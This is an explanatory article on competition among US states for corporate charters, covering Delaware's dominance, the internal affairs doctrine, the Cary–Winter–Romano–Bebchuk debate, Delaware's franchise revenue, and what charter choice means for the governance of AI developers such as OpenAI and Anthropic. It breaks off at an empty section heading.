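# Competition between US states for corporate charters, and what it means for the law governing AI developers

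## How a US company chooses its corporate law

States, rather than the federal government, charter most US business corporations, and a company's founders may choose any of the fifty. The chosen state's corporate law governs how shareholders elect directors, what directors owe to shareholders, and which lawsuits shareholders may bring. The company does not need to have offices, staff or customers in that state. More than half of the companies listed on US stock exchanges have chosen Delaware, a state of about one million people. Lawyers and economists call the rivalry among states to attract incorporations "charter competition". They have argued about whether shareholders gain or lose from it since 1974, when the law professor William Cary published an attack on Delaware's role.

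### The charter

A company comes into being when someone files a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with a state office. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* allows any person or company to file one, whether or not they reside in Delaware. The charter can be short, but it must give the company's name, an address in Delaware and an agent there who can receive legal papers, the company's purpose, the shares it may issue, and the name and address of whoever is filing. The purpose can simply be to carry on any lawful business. Founders may add other terms, such as separate voting rights for one class of shares, larger majorities for certain decisions, or a clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. They can also use these optional terms to set up an unusual arrangement of control.

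Under the Delaware Code, a company can use its agent's address as its Delaware address and needs no place of business in the state, so a company whose employees all work in California can still be a Delaware corporation.

Law professor Lynn LoPucki traces competition for corporate charters to three principles in *Corporate Charter Competition*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A corporation may incorporate in any state, every state will let it do business there, and the law of the state of incorporation governs its internal affairs wherever it operates. The competition depends on all three. If California could shut out companies with Delaware charters, or apply its own corporate law to them, a Delaware charter would be worth little to a company in San Francisco.

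A company can later reincorporate, that is, move its legal home to another state. According to Marcel Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, a listed company usually does this by setting up a subsidiary in the new state and merging into it. The board has to recommend the merger, and holders of a majority of the shares have to approve it. Little changes afterwards except the governing law. Kahan cites one count of 373 such moves by listed companies between 1991 and 2001, and another of 607 between 1995 and 2013.

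### Internal affairs and external law

Under the internal affairs doctrine, a company is subject to the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated, even when it does business elsewhere. Justice Holland's opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Vantagepoint Venture v. Examen, Inc.* (2005) gives the standard account of the doctrine's scope, which covers relationships among a corporation and its officers, directors and shareholders.

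In this case, the choice between Delaware and California law determined whether one investor could block a merger. Examen, a Delaware company, had agreed to merge with a subsidiary of the publisher Reed Elsevier. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm, owned 83% of Examen's preferred shares. Under Delaware law, preferred and common shares voted together, which left VantagePoint with only about 14% of the votes. VantagePoint argued that section 2115 of California's Corporations Code applied, which would have given the preferred shares a separate vote and VantagePoint a veto. That section applies California rules to an out-of-state company if more than half of its business is in California and Californians hold more than half of its voting shares. The Delaware court refused to apply it. Holland reasoned that directors and shareholders need to know in advance which rules bind them, but a company's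 sales and its shareholders' addresses change from year to year, so it might fall under California's rules one year and Delaware's the next. The court also held that the federal constitution required the same result.

California's courts may not follow the Delaware ruling, and a lawyer writing on JD Supra doubts that they will. The law firm Simpson Thacher notes that section 2115 exempts companies listed on the main stock exchanges, so the uncertainty mainly affects private companies. Even if California's courts don't follow the ruling, section 2116 of the California Corporations Code makes directors of an out-of-state company liable for breaches of official duty under the law of the place of incorporation, though a California court may hear the claim.

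External law is the law that binds a company because of what it does or where it does it. Holland's opinion leaves contracts and torts (civil wrongs such as negligent injury) outside the doctrine. *Facts and Myths*, an official Delaware page that defends the state's record, gives the example of a Delaware corporation with mines in ten other states. Each of those states regulates the mines in its own territory, and Delaware's mining law does not apply.

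An AI company might have a Delaware charter and a California headquarters. If a shareholder sues the directors for allegedly overpaying the chief executive, Delaware law decides the case because the dispute is internal to the company. If a user in Ohio sues over an injury they blame on the company's product, the court will ordinarily apply the tort law of Ohio or another state connected to the injury, and the charter does not protect the company. If California requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents, the company has to report because of the work it does there. Moving the charter to Texas would bring new disputes over executive pay under Texas law, but it would not change the injured user's claim or the duty to report.

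Lori Will (2026), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist court for company disputes, defends this division of labour in the speech *Back to Basics*. She treats environmental, labour and consumer law as boundaries within which a company must operate, and holds that corporate law should not be used to redraw them. Mark Loewenstein (2000), in *Delaware as Demon*, concludes that corporate law therefore has a limited effect on the broader public.

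Corporate law and direct regulation overlap. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors may not have a company break the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that it has policies for obeying the regulations that apply to it. If a developer ignored California's reporting rule, California's regulators could act against it, and a shareholder could separately sue its directors under Delaware law for failing to oversee compliance. Such suits seldom succeed. Will quotes an earlier Delaware opinion that described the claim as the hardest to win in corporate law, but thinks plaintiffs have since stretched it.

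### Those who run a company and those who own it

A company's managers, meaning its directors and senior officers, run its business, but their interests only partly overlap with those of its shareholders. Managers may want higher pay than their work justifies, or protection against a takeover that would raise the share price but put them out of a job. If thousands of people each hold a small fraction of the shares, hardly any of them has reason to study what the managers are doing. Kahan argues that this problem has shrunk because mutual funds and pension funds now hold much larger stakes than individual investors used to, vote on the same questions at many companies, and can hire advisers to help them decide how to vote.

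Some companies have a controller, a shareholder or group with enough votes to decide what the company does. When Dell Technologies moved from Delaware to Texas in June 2026, its founder Michael Dell held 78% of the votes, according to *DExit Trends* by the consultancy Analysis Group, and the move passed with 94% in favour. At the software company Datadog, which left for Nevada two months earlier, the largest voting shareholder held 17% and the proposal got 57%. In a company with a controller, minority shareholders worry less about idle or overpaid managers than about the controller, who might, for instance, have the company overpay for an asset from the controller's other business.

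A state collects fees and annual taxes from the companies that incorporate there, and in Delaware these make up a large part of public revenue. Loewenstein points out that lawyers in other states lose nothing by Delaware's success, because they can form a Delaware company as easily as one in their own state, while Delaware lawyers earn fees from advice on Delaware law and from lawsuits in the state's courts. Delaware lawyers also help to write the law. Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series* (2026) explains that a council of the state bar association reviews the corporate statute every year. Employees, customers and the public have no vote when a company picks its state.

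Managers have more power than shareholders to choose the state in which a company is incorporated. The merger normally needs the board's recommendation, so shareholders can reject a move that the board proposes but cannot carry out one that it opposes. Managers who dominate their board can therefore keep a company in its current state even if most shareholders would rather leave.

### Fiduciary duty and the derivative suit

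Shareholders cannot supervise every decision, so corporate law places fiduciary duties on the people who make them. These are the obligations of someone who looks after another's property. Will reduces them to two promises, to be loyal and to be careful. Loyalty means that directors put the company and its shareholders ahead of themselves. Care means that they inform themselves and ask hard questions before deciding. A decision made that way does not breach the duty, even if it loses a lot of money.

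Courts protect such decisions through the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors without a conflict of interest acted properly. Will defends the rule by arguing that directors who faced a lawsuit over every failed risk would stop taking risks. In practice, the rule leaves the duty of care rather weak. *The Delaware Way* puts the threshold for liability at gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do, and even then the charter may excuse directors from paying damages. The Delaware Code does not let a charter excuse disloyalty in the same way, so fiduciary law constrains directors mainly through the duty of loyalty. If most of a board has a personal interest in a deal, the directors must generally prove in court that it was fair. In 2025, Delaware's legislature loosened the rules for deals with controlling shareholders.

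The duty of loyalty requires directors of an ordinary Delaware company to pursue long-term value for shareholders. They may help employees or the environment only as a means to that end. Will argues, without dismissing those interests, that a board able to justify any decision by pointing to one group or another would be accountable to no one.

A duty is worth little unless somebody can enforce it. If directors overpay the chief executive, the company loses the money, so the right to sue belongs to the company. But the directors control the company and are unlikely to sue themselves. The casebook chapter *The Basics* describes the remedy that courts devised, the derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues in the company's name because the directors have refused to. Any damages go to the company, and the shareholder who sued gains only through the value of their shares. Someone with a small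 holding therefore has little incentive to sue, and rules that make such suits easier or harder to bring can matter as much as the duties themselves.

When a company chooses a state, it often also chooses the courts that will hear its corporate disputes. Delaware allows a charter to require that shareholders bring claims for breach of duty only in Delaware's courts, and it forbids charters from barring those claims there.

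### From New Jersey to Delaware

In the 1890s New Jersey led the competition for corporate charters, with a permissive corporation law that attracted large companies and the fees they paid. Delaware modelled its 1899 general corporation law on New Jersey's, but remained a minor competitor for more than a decade.

In 1913 New Jersey's legislature, pressed by Governor Woodrow Wilson, the US president-elect, passed seven statutes known as the "seven sisters", which among other things restricted mergers. Delaware offered much the same corporation law without the new restrictions. It also offered some assurance against a similar change, because its 1897 constitution required two thirds of each house of the legislature to approve any amendment to that law. New Jersey repealed the seven statutes within five years, but according to *SB 75 May Prove To Be Delaware's Seven Sisters* (2015), this was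 too late to undo the harm to the state's charter business.

New Jersey lost companies after it tightened its corporate law, and repealing the changes did not bring them back. This suggests that the text of the statute was only part of what had attracted them. Kahan's account of Delaware's position today offers a likely explanation. Once many companies share a state's law, lawyers and investors know it well and judges keep adding decisions that clarify it, which gives the next company more reason to choose the same state.

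Delaware's lead has grown since. In January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange, or 40%, had Delaware charters, according to Cary's count as reported by Loewenstein. Over half of all publicly traded US companies and 66.7% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, now have them, according to the Delaware Department of State's *Business* page. The state also advertises a total of about 2.28 million business entities, but that total is a poor guide to listed companies because the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics* classes 72% of the entities as limited liability companies, a simpler form that small businesses favour.

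New listings are a better sign of what companies now prefer, and in 2025 a clear majority were Delaware companies. The Division puts Delaware's share of US companies that first sold shares to the public that year at nearly 70%. *DExit* (2026) reports figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey that put it just under 62%, down from over 80% in 2022 to 2024. The two sources may be counting different sets of offerings.

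### Two Delaware companies in San Francisco

OpenAI Group, which runs the business behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, both have their headquarters in San Francisco and their charters in Delaware. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' returns. California can regulate their work and hear claims from people their products injure, wherever they are chartered. Delaware law governs how the companies are controlled, including the powers of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI Group, and of a trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors but has no claim on its profits. It also determines who can sue if the directors neglect the public benefit. Either company could put these arrangements under another state's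 law by moving its charter there, without leaving San Francisco.

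## The arguments of Cary, Winter and Romano

William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, made the case against Delaware in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). Yale law professor Ralph Winter answered him in 1977, and Roberta Romano extended Winter's answer in 1985 and 1993. In 1992 Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard made Cary's case again, using economic reasoning that Cary had mostly left out.

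Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, lists two assumptions that Cary and Winter shared: companies look for the state whose corporate law they prefer and can move there fairly cheaply, and states shape their law to win or keep the fees companies pay. (Some later scholars doubt that states compete much at all.) Cary and Winter disagreed about whose preferences a company acts on when it picks a state.

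### Cary's case against Delaware

Cary's argument has three premises:

1. Delaware relies on the money it collects from companies with Delaware charters. Romano puts this at an average of 17% of the state's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000, and at 20% or more from 1992 on.
2. Managers, in practice, decide where a company has its charter.
3. A state that relies on charter revenue will give managers the law they want, and other states have to follow or lose their companies.

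Cary concluded that Delaware's statutes and judgments both favour managers, and that competition for charters pushes every state's law in the same direction, which he called a "race for the bottom". He pointed to Delaware's 1967 revision of its corporation law, which a committee made up largely of corporate lawyers had drafted. He also noted that the state's senior judges came from the same small circle of lawyers and politicians, and he reviewed their decisions. *Federalism and Takeover Law* (Bebchuk and Ferrell, 1999) lists the subjects he covered: contests for shareholders' votes, transactions that amount to mergers but are not called mergers, fairness between parent companies and their subsidiaries, and directors' duty of care.

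Cary criticised the Delaware Supreme Court's decision on the duty of care in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963). Allis-Chalmers, an electrical equipment maker with more than 30,000 employees, had pleaded guilty to price fixing, as had several of its staff. A shareholder brought a derivative suit against the directors for failing to notice. The company had accepted federal orders over alleged price fixing in 1937, but the court held that this had not put the directors on notice. It said directors may trust their subordinates until something gives them cause for suspicion, and need not set up a system to look for wrongdoing. Cary thought this standard required almost nothing of a board. Delaware's duty to make a good-faith effort at oversight dates from a 1996 Court of Chancery decision.

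In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), Sinclair owned 97% of a Venezuelan oil subsidiary and had it pay out $108 million in dividends over seven years, $38 million more than it earned. A minority shareholder argued that Sinclair needed the cash and had left the subsidiary without money to grow. The court applied the business judgment rule to the dividends because the minority had received its proportionate share of each one. Sinclair would have had to prove them fair only if it had taken something the minority did not get. The court did rule against Sinclair for letting a sister company break its contract with the subsidiary. Cary thought a controlling shareholder should have to justify its conduct more often than the court's test required.

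Decisions like these can show that Delaware's judges were lenient, but not that charter revenue made them so, since a judge with no interest in the revenue might also hesitate to second-guess a dividend. They also don't show that leniency costs shareholders money, because stricter rules bring more lawsuits and more cautious boards, and shareholders pay for both. Bebchuk and Ferrell, who side with Cary, say his argument was especially thin on why managers would want law that differs from what shareholders want.

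Cary thought it politically unrealistic for the federal government to charter large companies itself, so he proposed federal minimum standards instead. Companies above a certain size would still choose where to incorporate, but a federal statute would set fiduciary duties for their directors, officers and controllers, require deals in which directors had a personal interest to be fair, require more frequent shareholder votes, and abolish non-voting shares. Because these rules would apply in every state, managers would gain little by choosing Delaware.

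### Winter's answer

In *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977), Winter accepts that managers choose the state of incorporation and act in their own interest. He argues that choosing law that harms shareholders would not serve that interest, because investors would notice and the managers would suffer as a result.

Suppose a company can be expected to earn $10 million a year for its shareholders, who want a 10% return, so its shares are worth $100 million. If its state's law lets managers divert $1 million of those earnings to themselves every year, investors will pay only $90 million. When the company sells new shares to build a factory, it has to give up more of its ownership for each dollar it raises. Its cost of capital is therefore higher than that of a competitor under better law, and over time it may lose business to that competitor. A bidder could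 also buy the whole company for a little over $90 million, dismiss the managers, stop the diversion and own a company worth $100 million. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore have reason to seek law that investors like, and states that want their fees have reason to provide it.

Winter reached the opposite conclusion from Cary by adding one premise, that markets for capital and for control of companies punish managers who choose a state badly. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two law professors who developed the same view in the 1980s, focused mainly on the moment when a company first sells shares to the public. According to Bebchuk's summary of their reasoning in *Competing Views on the Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (2022), investors consider the company's choice of state, along with everything else in the offer, when deciding what to pay, so the seller gets more for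 the shares by choosing good law.

Ahdieh (2009), in *Trapped in a Metaphor*, argues that scholars have wrongly described the Cary–Winter exchange as being about a single race among states. He sees two competitions, one among managers and one among states, and thinks only the first bears on the old problem of the separation of ownership from control. This is a fair reading of Winter, whose argument depends on investors paying less for shares in badly governed companies. If they did not, shareholders would gain nothing from competition among states, however intense it was.

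The argument also depends on the costs of a takeover, which Winter did not measure. The bidder in the example has to pay lawyers and bankers, and usually has to offer shareholders well above the market price. If those costs exceed $10 million, no bid comes and the managers keep their $1 million a year. Unlike Cary's reading of cases, Winter's reasoning does produce a testable prediction. If Delaware's law harms shareholders, a company's share price should fall when it moves there. Researchers have since run event studies to test this.

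### Romano and the promise to keep the law current

Winter explained why managers would want good law, but not why so many of them would choose the law of one small state and stay there for decades. Romano (1985), in *Law as a product*, treated corporate law as something that states produce and companies buy with incorporation fees and annual franchise taxes. She developed the theory further in her book *The Genius of American Corporate Law* (1993).

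After a company incorporates in a state, the state may change its law, as New Jersey did in 1913, or fail to update it when business changes. Reincorporating elsewhere takes time and incurs legal fees. A company that expects to last for decades therefore wants some assurance about how the state will behave in future, as well as a good statute today.

Romano argues that Delaware succeeds because its dependence on charter revenue provides this assurance. A state that gets a fifth of its taxes from companies would hurt itself badly if it let its law become outdated or turned against them. Romano points out that many states raise more money than Delaware from franchise taxes, but it is such a small share of their income that they could lose it without much harm. Delaware's high fees therefore help attract companies, because they keep the state dependent on them. Only a few states are small enough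 to copy this. Delaware's expert judges and large stock of past decisions also reassure companies, because the state's investment in them would lose much of its value if companies left.

The theory fits an episode from the 1980s. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held a company's directors personally liable for approving a merger without properly informing themselves. Insurance for directors was already becoming scarce and expensive. Delaware's legislature responded by allowing the charter clause that excuses directors from damages for carelessness, if shareholders vote for it. By 1987, according to Romano, 35 states had reduced directors' exposure to lawsuits. Indiana went further than Delaware and cut the liability without requiring a shareholder vote. Romano observes that a race to the bottom would have led other states to copy Indiana, but most copied Delaware.

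Romano's commitment theory starts from the same fact as Cary's argument, that Delaware depends on keeping its companies. Cary inferred that the state must please managers, while Romano inferred that companies can rely on the state to be responsive. Both can be true, because a state that is responsive to companies may be responding to their managers or to their shareholders. Romano's theory explains well why one state leads and keeps its lead. To show that shareholders benefit, she also needs Winter's premise or direct evidence about share prices.

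When Romano surveyed California lawyers in the early 1980s, they said they recommended Delaware because they could advise with confidence on what its law allowed, which they could not do under California's. Only 11% of the companies in her sample adopted takeover defences when they moved. That counts against the idea that managers moved mainly for protection, although managers can have other private reasons that a survey of their lawyers would not reveal.

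### Bebchuk's division of the field

Bebchuk (1992), in *Federalism and the Corporation*, argued that competition may work well for some rules of corporate law and badly for others, rather than being good or bad for corporate law as a whole. The result depends on how each rule affects the people who choose where to incorporate. Bebchuk and Ferrell restate the three kinds of rule for which he expected competition to fail. The first kind moves value to managers or controllers in amounts that are significant relative to the rule's effect on shareholders. The second weakens the market pressures on which Winter relied, above all by obstructing takeovers. The third affects people who are neither managers nor shareholders, such as the company's creditors.

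Outside these areas, Bebchuk mostly agrees with Winter. A clumsy merger procedure wastes the company's money without enriching anyone in charge, so managers have good reason to prefer a state with a better one. Most provisions in a corporation statute are of this sort, which helps explain why people who use Delaware law every day often speak well of it.

### A rule worth $20 million to managers

Winter and Cary can each be right about the same rule. Suppose a state adopts a rule that gives a company's managers $20 million and costs its shareholders $30 million. The net loss is $10 million, so nobody who bore all of the rule's effects would want it. The table shows what three decision-makers would gain or lose from it.

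| Who decides | Share of company owned | Gain as manager | Loss as shareholder | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers of a listed company | 5% | $20 million | $1.5 million | gain of $18.5 million |
| Founder before a share sale | 100% | $20 million | $30 million | loss of $10 million |
| Founder with outside investors, before a share sale | 40% | $20 million | $12 million | gain of $8 million |

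The managers of the listed company want the rule because they own only 5% of the shares, so they bear $1.5 million of the shareholders' $30 million loss and keep the whole $20 million gain. The founder owns all of the other company and is about to sell 95% of the shares but stay on as chief executive. Buyers who saw the rule would pay $28.5 million less for those shares, and the founder's remaining 5% would be worth $1.5 million less. The founder would lose $30 million as an owner and gain $20 million as a manager, and so picks a state without the rule.

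Managers who own a fraction *s* of the company want a rule whenever their gain from it, *G*, is greater than *s* × *L*, where *L* is the total loss to shareholders. For the sole founder *s* is 1, so the founder wants only rules that create more value than they destroy. With the figures above, anyone who will collect the $20 million wants the rule if they own less than two thirds of the company.

The same condition explains why Bebchuk is concerned with rules that move large sums to managers. Managers who own 5% of the shares will turn down a rule that costs shareholders $30 million if the managers gain less than $1.5 million from it. For example, they would reject a clumsy filing procedure that saved them $200,000 worth of time but cost the company $30 million. Their own stake protects shareholders from such a rule, even without a sole founder or a share sale.

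So Winter, Easterbrook and Fischel's argument is stronger when a company is about to sell shares, and Cary and Bebchuk's is stronger years later, when managers with small stakes are in charge. Bebchuk calls the later problems "mid-stream". He argues that even a company that goes public with good terms may last for decades, during which its managers may block changes that would help shareholders or bring in changes that hurt them.

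Both halves of the example rest on assumptions. The most important one for the founder is that buyers notice the rule and work out what it will cost them. If they overlook it, the founder gets full price for the 95% and loses only $1.5 million on the shares the founder keeps, ending up as well off as the managers of the listed company. Bebchuk doubts that investors fully account for such terms in the price they pay, and his later work questions whether the takeover defences and unequal voting rights in many companies' first charters are efficient.

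Buyers must also believe that the law will stay as it is, which Bebchuk and Ferrell think would often be naive. If buyers expect the state to adopt the rule later, or expect the managers to move the company to a state that already has it, they will pay $28.5 million less for the 95% whichever state the founder picks, so the founder gains nothing by picking a state without the rule. A founder who owns less than the whole company also has less incentive to avoid the rule, as the table's third row shows. But the early investors, who own the other 60% in that row, would lose $18 million and usually have enough bargaining power to object.

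The example assumes that the listed company's managers can get the rule even though shareholders have to approve any move to another state. Shareholders who understood that they stood to lose $28.5 million would vote against the move. The example is therefore a better fit for a company whose own state changes its law than for one that moves, because a new statute or judgment takes effect without a shareholder vote. It can also fit a move that the board presents together with something shareholders want, or one where a controlling shareholder has enough votes to approve it.

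The table leaves out the threat of a takeover, which is central to Winter's argument. Suppose the managers together value their jobs at $50 million. The prospect of losing them would cancel the $18.5 million gain only if the rule raised the chance of a takeover by at least 37 percentage points. In a company worth $3 billion, a loss of $30 million takes 1% off the share price, and hardly any bidder would act on that. In a company worth $100 million, the same loss takes off 30%, and the managers would have reason to worry. Winter's mechanism therefore protects shareholders best against rules that cause large losses relative to the company's size.

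Eldar and Magnolfi (2025), in *Explaining Delaware's Dominance*, find that companies with more institutional shareholders, such as pension and mutual funds, are more likely to choose Delaware when they first go public, while companies exposed to takeovers are more likely to move there later. The first finding fits Winter's argument, since institutions are the investors best able to account for a state's law when they price shares. Eldar and Magnolfi attribute the second to these companies' greater need for Delaware's flexible, judge-made standards, though it might fit Cary's argument if managers were moving for protection. *Should Corporate Law Go Private* (2025) argues that the whole debate is too simple, partly because companies differ so much in what they need from corporate law.

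### The dispute over takeover law

Takeovers are the hardest case for Winter's argument, because states can keep out the bidders who discipline managers. In the 1999 paper, Bebchuk and Ferrell imagine two sets of takeover rules, one best for shareholders and one more restrictive. Share prices are lower under the restrictive rules, which by Winter's reasoning should attract bidders. But those rules also make each bid harder, and if they make it hard enough, managers' jobs are safer despite the lower share price. Owning shares does not change this, because managers with, say, 3% of the stock may care far more about keeping control than about a modest fall in the value of their shares.

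Romano had suggested in her 1993 book that managers are sometimes bidders themselves, so they should dislike rules that get in the way of their own acquisitions. Bebchuk and Ferrell reply that managers have much more at stake when their company is the target. They may lose their careers if it is taken over, while a manager whose bid fails can look for another target or pay more. A company's choice of state also has little effect on its own bids, because the law of the target's state governs them.

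Bebchuk and Ferrell then argue that a state like Delaware has more reason to please the companies it already has than to attract new ones, because thousands of existing companies could leave and only a limited number go public each year. Since only managers can start a move to another state, they infer that Delaware will cater to managers, whatever managers want, and that a state that won many charters by favouring shareholders would in time face the same temptation. If they are right, Delaware's dependence on its companies, which Romano describes as a hostage, works against shareholders because it gives the state more reason to fear managers who could move their companies elsewhere.

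Bebchuk and Ferrell describe how states kept passing laws until takeovers became difficult. Virginia passed the first takeover statute in 1968, and 36 states followed within thirteen years. After a 1982 Supreme Court decision cast doubt on those laws, 37 states passed new ones within eight years. Some of these had a sensible purpose. Shareholders may sell to a bidder only because they fear being left with a small, less valuable holding if everyone else sells, and a statute that puts the acquisition to a shareholder vote removes that pressure. But states then added restrictions that did not address this problem or any other that Bebchuk and Ferrell could identify.

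Court decisions mattered even more. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court approved the "poison pill", which boards can adopt without asking shareholders. It makes a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive, for instance by letting every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount. Later decisions let boards keep the pill in place and refuse an offer. By contrast, Britain's City Code, written by a self-regulating body in London, severely restricts how a target's managers may resist a bid. Bebchuk and Ferrell suggest that this body had stronger reasons than US states to care about shareholders.

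Romano accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion, arguing that takeover statutes are an anomaly. Most changes to corporate law start with a state's corporate lawyers, but outside Delaware, takeover statutes typically started with a single local company facing a hostile bid, or with a chamber of commerce acting for one. Delaware usually adopts new corporate law early, but more than twenty states passed second-generation takeover laws before it did. Delaware's law was also milder, exempting bidders who acquired enough of the shares and restricting others for fewer years. Most states that later passed the same type of law copied the shorter period. If charter competition were producing these statutes, we would expect Delaware, the state that competes hardest for charters, to have been among the first to pass them.

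That is a good reply about the statutes, but it explains less about the poison pill, which Delaware's courts approved and which Bebchuk and Ferrell consider the greater obstacle. They add that the differences between states are small compared with how far nearly all of them moved in the same direction. Romano herself concludes that competition has not worked well for takeover law, since at least some of the statutes reduced shareholders' wealth. Easterbrook and Fischel opposed takeover defences too, and Bebchuk and Ferrell criticise supporters of competition for praising the process while condemning one of its most important products.

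The two sides still disagree about how far the failure extends and whether the federal government would do better. Romano treats takeovers as an endgame, in which managers who are about to lose their jobs have little to gain from pleasing investors, so the pressures that normally discipline them stop working. She sees no reason to generalise from that. Bebchuk argues that the same weakness appears wherever a rule brings managers or controlling shareholders a large private gain, as with a controlling shareholder's dealings with the company, and that takeovers are only the clearest example.

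Easterbrook and Fischel distrusted federal law because a company can escape a bad state statute much more easily than a bad national one. As they put it, "it is harder to move to France than to Nevada." Bebchuk designed a remedy to meet that objection. Congress would offer companies an optional federal charter and let shareholders of listed companies move the company to another state without the board's consent. No company would have to accept any federal rule on the substance of corporate law. To keep its companies, a state would then have to satisfy shareholders as well as managers. Bebchuk argues that even people who trust competition have no good reason to refuse this. His argument is strong because the remedy gives the power to choose to shareholders, whom Winter and Romano say the competition already serves.

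### Shareholder value as the common measure

Cary, Winter, Romano and Bebchuk all judge corporate law mainly by what it does for shareholders. Cary argued that Delaware failed them, and Winter replied that Delaware would lose charters if it did. Romano justifies the focus on shareholders by pointing out that they are paid last, after workers, lenders and suppliers have received what their contracts promise. She argues that a company run in shareholders' interests will therefore tend to maximise its total value, which benefits everyone who deals with it. She also holds that corporate law has no significant effects on outsiders, because it governs only relations between managers and shareholders.

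In 1992 Bebchuk included rules that affect outsiders among those for which competition fails, but his 1999 paper with Ferrell sets outsiders aside and discusses only shareholder wealth. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a rule adds $10 million to the value of a company's shares and costs its creditors or neighbours $50 million. The founder wants the rule because buyers will pay more for the shares, and managers who own 5% of the shares want it too, as do the other shareholders. The rule would look like a success in a study of share prices, even if the $50 million loss fell on people harmed by an AI company's products.

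## Do states compete for charters, and for whose favour?

Cary and Winter both assumed that states compete for charters. Everyone in the debate agrees that Delaware does, but scholars hardly examined whether any other state tries to compete until 2002, when two papers looked at what states earn from charters, what they do to win them, and where companies incorporate.

### What Delaware earns

The Delaware Economic and Financial Advisory Council (DEFAC) makes the state's official revenue forecasts. According to DEFAC's *Background Detail for the Preparation of the June 2026 General Fund Revenue* (2026), the corporate franchise tax brought in about $1.3 billion after refunds in fiscal 2025. The Delaware Department of State's *DOS Incorporation Report* (2026) uses a wider measure that also includes limited liability companies (LLCs), partnerships and filing fees.

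| Revenue, $ million | Fiscal 2025 (actual) | Fiscal 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate franchise tax, after refunds | 1,304.2 | 1,316.0 |
| Annual tax on LLCs and partnerships | 522.1 | 575.0 |
| Business entity fees | 171.4 | 185.0 |
| Fees for registering lenders' claims on property | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| Total | 2,030.2 | 2,111.0 |
| Total as a share of the General Fund | 30.3% | 30.2% |

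DEFAC (2026) put the General Fund, Delaware's main operating account, at $7,000.7 million for fiscal 2026. The franchise tax alone is about 19% of that, or roughly $1,300 per resident, and is the better measure of what Delaware stands to lose if corporations leave. Bouthier (2026), in *Examining the corporate franchise's impact on Delaware's economy*, puts the whole business at more than a third of the operating budget. The difference may come from unclaimed property, such as uncashed dividends, which Delaware can often collect because the company holding it is chartered there. Adding that would bring the 2026 share to about 35%.

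DEFAC expects almost no growth in franchise tax revenue through fiscal 2028, but $137.6 million more a year from LLCs and partnerships. The Caesar Rodney Institute, a Delaware advocacy group, attributes the increase to a May 2026 law that raised the annual tax on LLCs and partnerships from $300 to $400, and argues that the charter business has stalled. State officials point to the number of new entities, which was 15.4% above the 2024 figure according to the minutes of DEFAC's May meeting. Both claims can be true because most new entities are LLCs, which pay no franchise tax.

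A Delaware corporation's franchise tax depends on the number of shares its charter authorises or, if this gives a lower figure, on a formula that also takes account of its assets and issued shares. The tax does not depend on the company's profits or on how much business it does in Delaware. In 2002 the tax was capped at $150,000 a year. The legislature raised the cap in 2017, to $200,000 for most companies and $250,000 for the largest listed ones. Losing even the most valuable company therefore costs Delaware less than 0.02% of its franchise tax revenue. A departure that other companies might follow is a much greater threat to that revenue.

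### What other states earn, and what they do

Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argue that only Delaware makes a serious effort to attract listed companies. They imagined a company with 100 million authorised shares and $600 million of assets, and calculated how much more tax each state would collect each year if the company were chartered there. If the company did no business in the state, only Delaware and Georgia would gain more than $1,000. If it did some business there, only Delaware would gain more than $20, because most states taxed local business in the same way wherever a company was chartered. Even if Georgia had won a fifth of all listed companies, it would have earned less than $9 million a year.

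Nevada, often described as Delaware's main rival, had about 250 listed companies at the time, of which about 200 had their headquarters elsewhere. Kahan and Kamar estimate that these brought the state $26,200 a year in annual and initial fees. Nevada earned far more, perhaps $20 million, from small private companies, and promoted itself to them with features such as secrecy about who owned their shares.

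Charters also bring work to local lawyers, but not much. Kahan and Kamar estimated that this work brought Delaware's lawyers an extra $227 million in revenue in 2001, about as much as one large law firm outside New York earned. Most of that paid for the lawyers' time and expenses, so the gain to the state was smaller.

States have made little effort to attract charters, which fits these modest rewards. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without juries, cost about $2 million a year for five judges, yet no other state had copied it. The business courts that a few states set up after 1992 kept juries, mostly heard ordinary commercial cases, and were mainly meant to reduce delays. Most early takeover statutes protected local companies wherever they were incorporated. A state that wanted more charters would have protected only companies incorporated there. States began to require local incorporation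 only after the Supreme Court ruled against the earlier design.

Local politics often discouraged states from competing for charters. New York made a company's ten largest shareholders personally liable for unpaid wages, which many lawyers regarded as a reason not to incorporate there, but unions blocked repeal. Illinois took seven years to follow Delaware in letting companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness, even though the directors in *Van Gorkom* all lived in Illinois. Legislators there were reluctant to be seen protecting boards after a wave of savings bank failures.

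Romano replies that most states compete defensively, trying to keep local companies rather than win new ones. When states limited directors' liability in the 1980s, several did so to stop companies from moving to Delaware, according to legislative records and lawyers' commentaries in those states. She also found that states that raise a larger share of their tax revenue from franchise taxes adopt new corporate law sooner.

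Kahan and Kamar answer the second point well. Outside Delaware, franchise taxes fall mainly on companies that do business in the state, so a wish for more charters cannot explain the correlation. The legislative records are harder to dismiss because they are direct evidence of motive, but they concern a reform that cost states nothing and that local lawyers wanted anyway. Romano and her critics largely agree that most states update their statutes when lawyers ask and spend little on anything else, but they disagree about whether to call this competition.

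### Where companies outside Delaware incorporate

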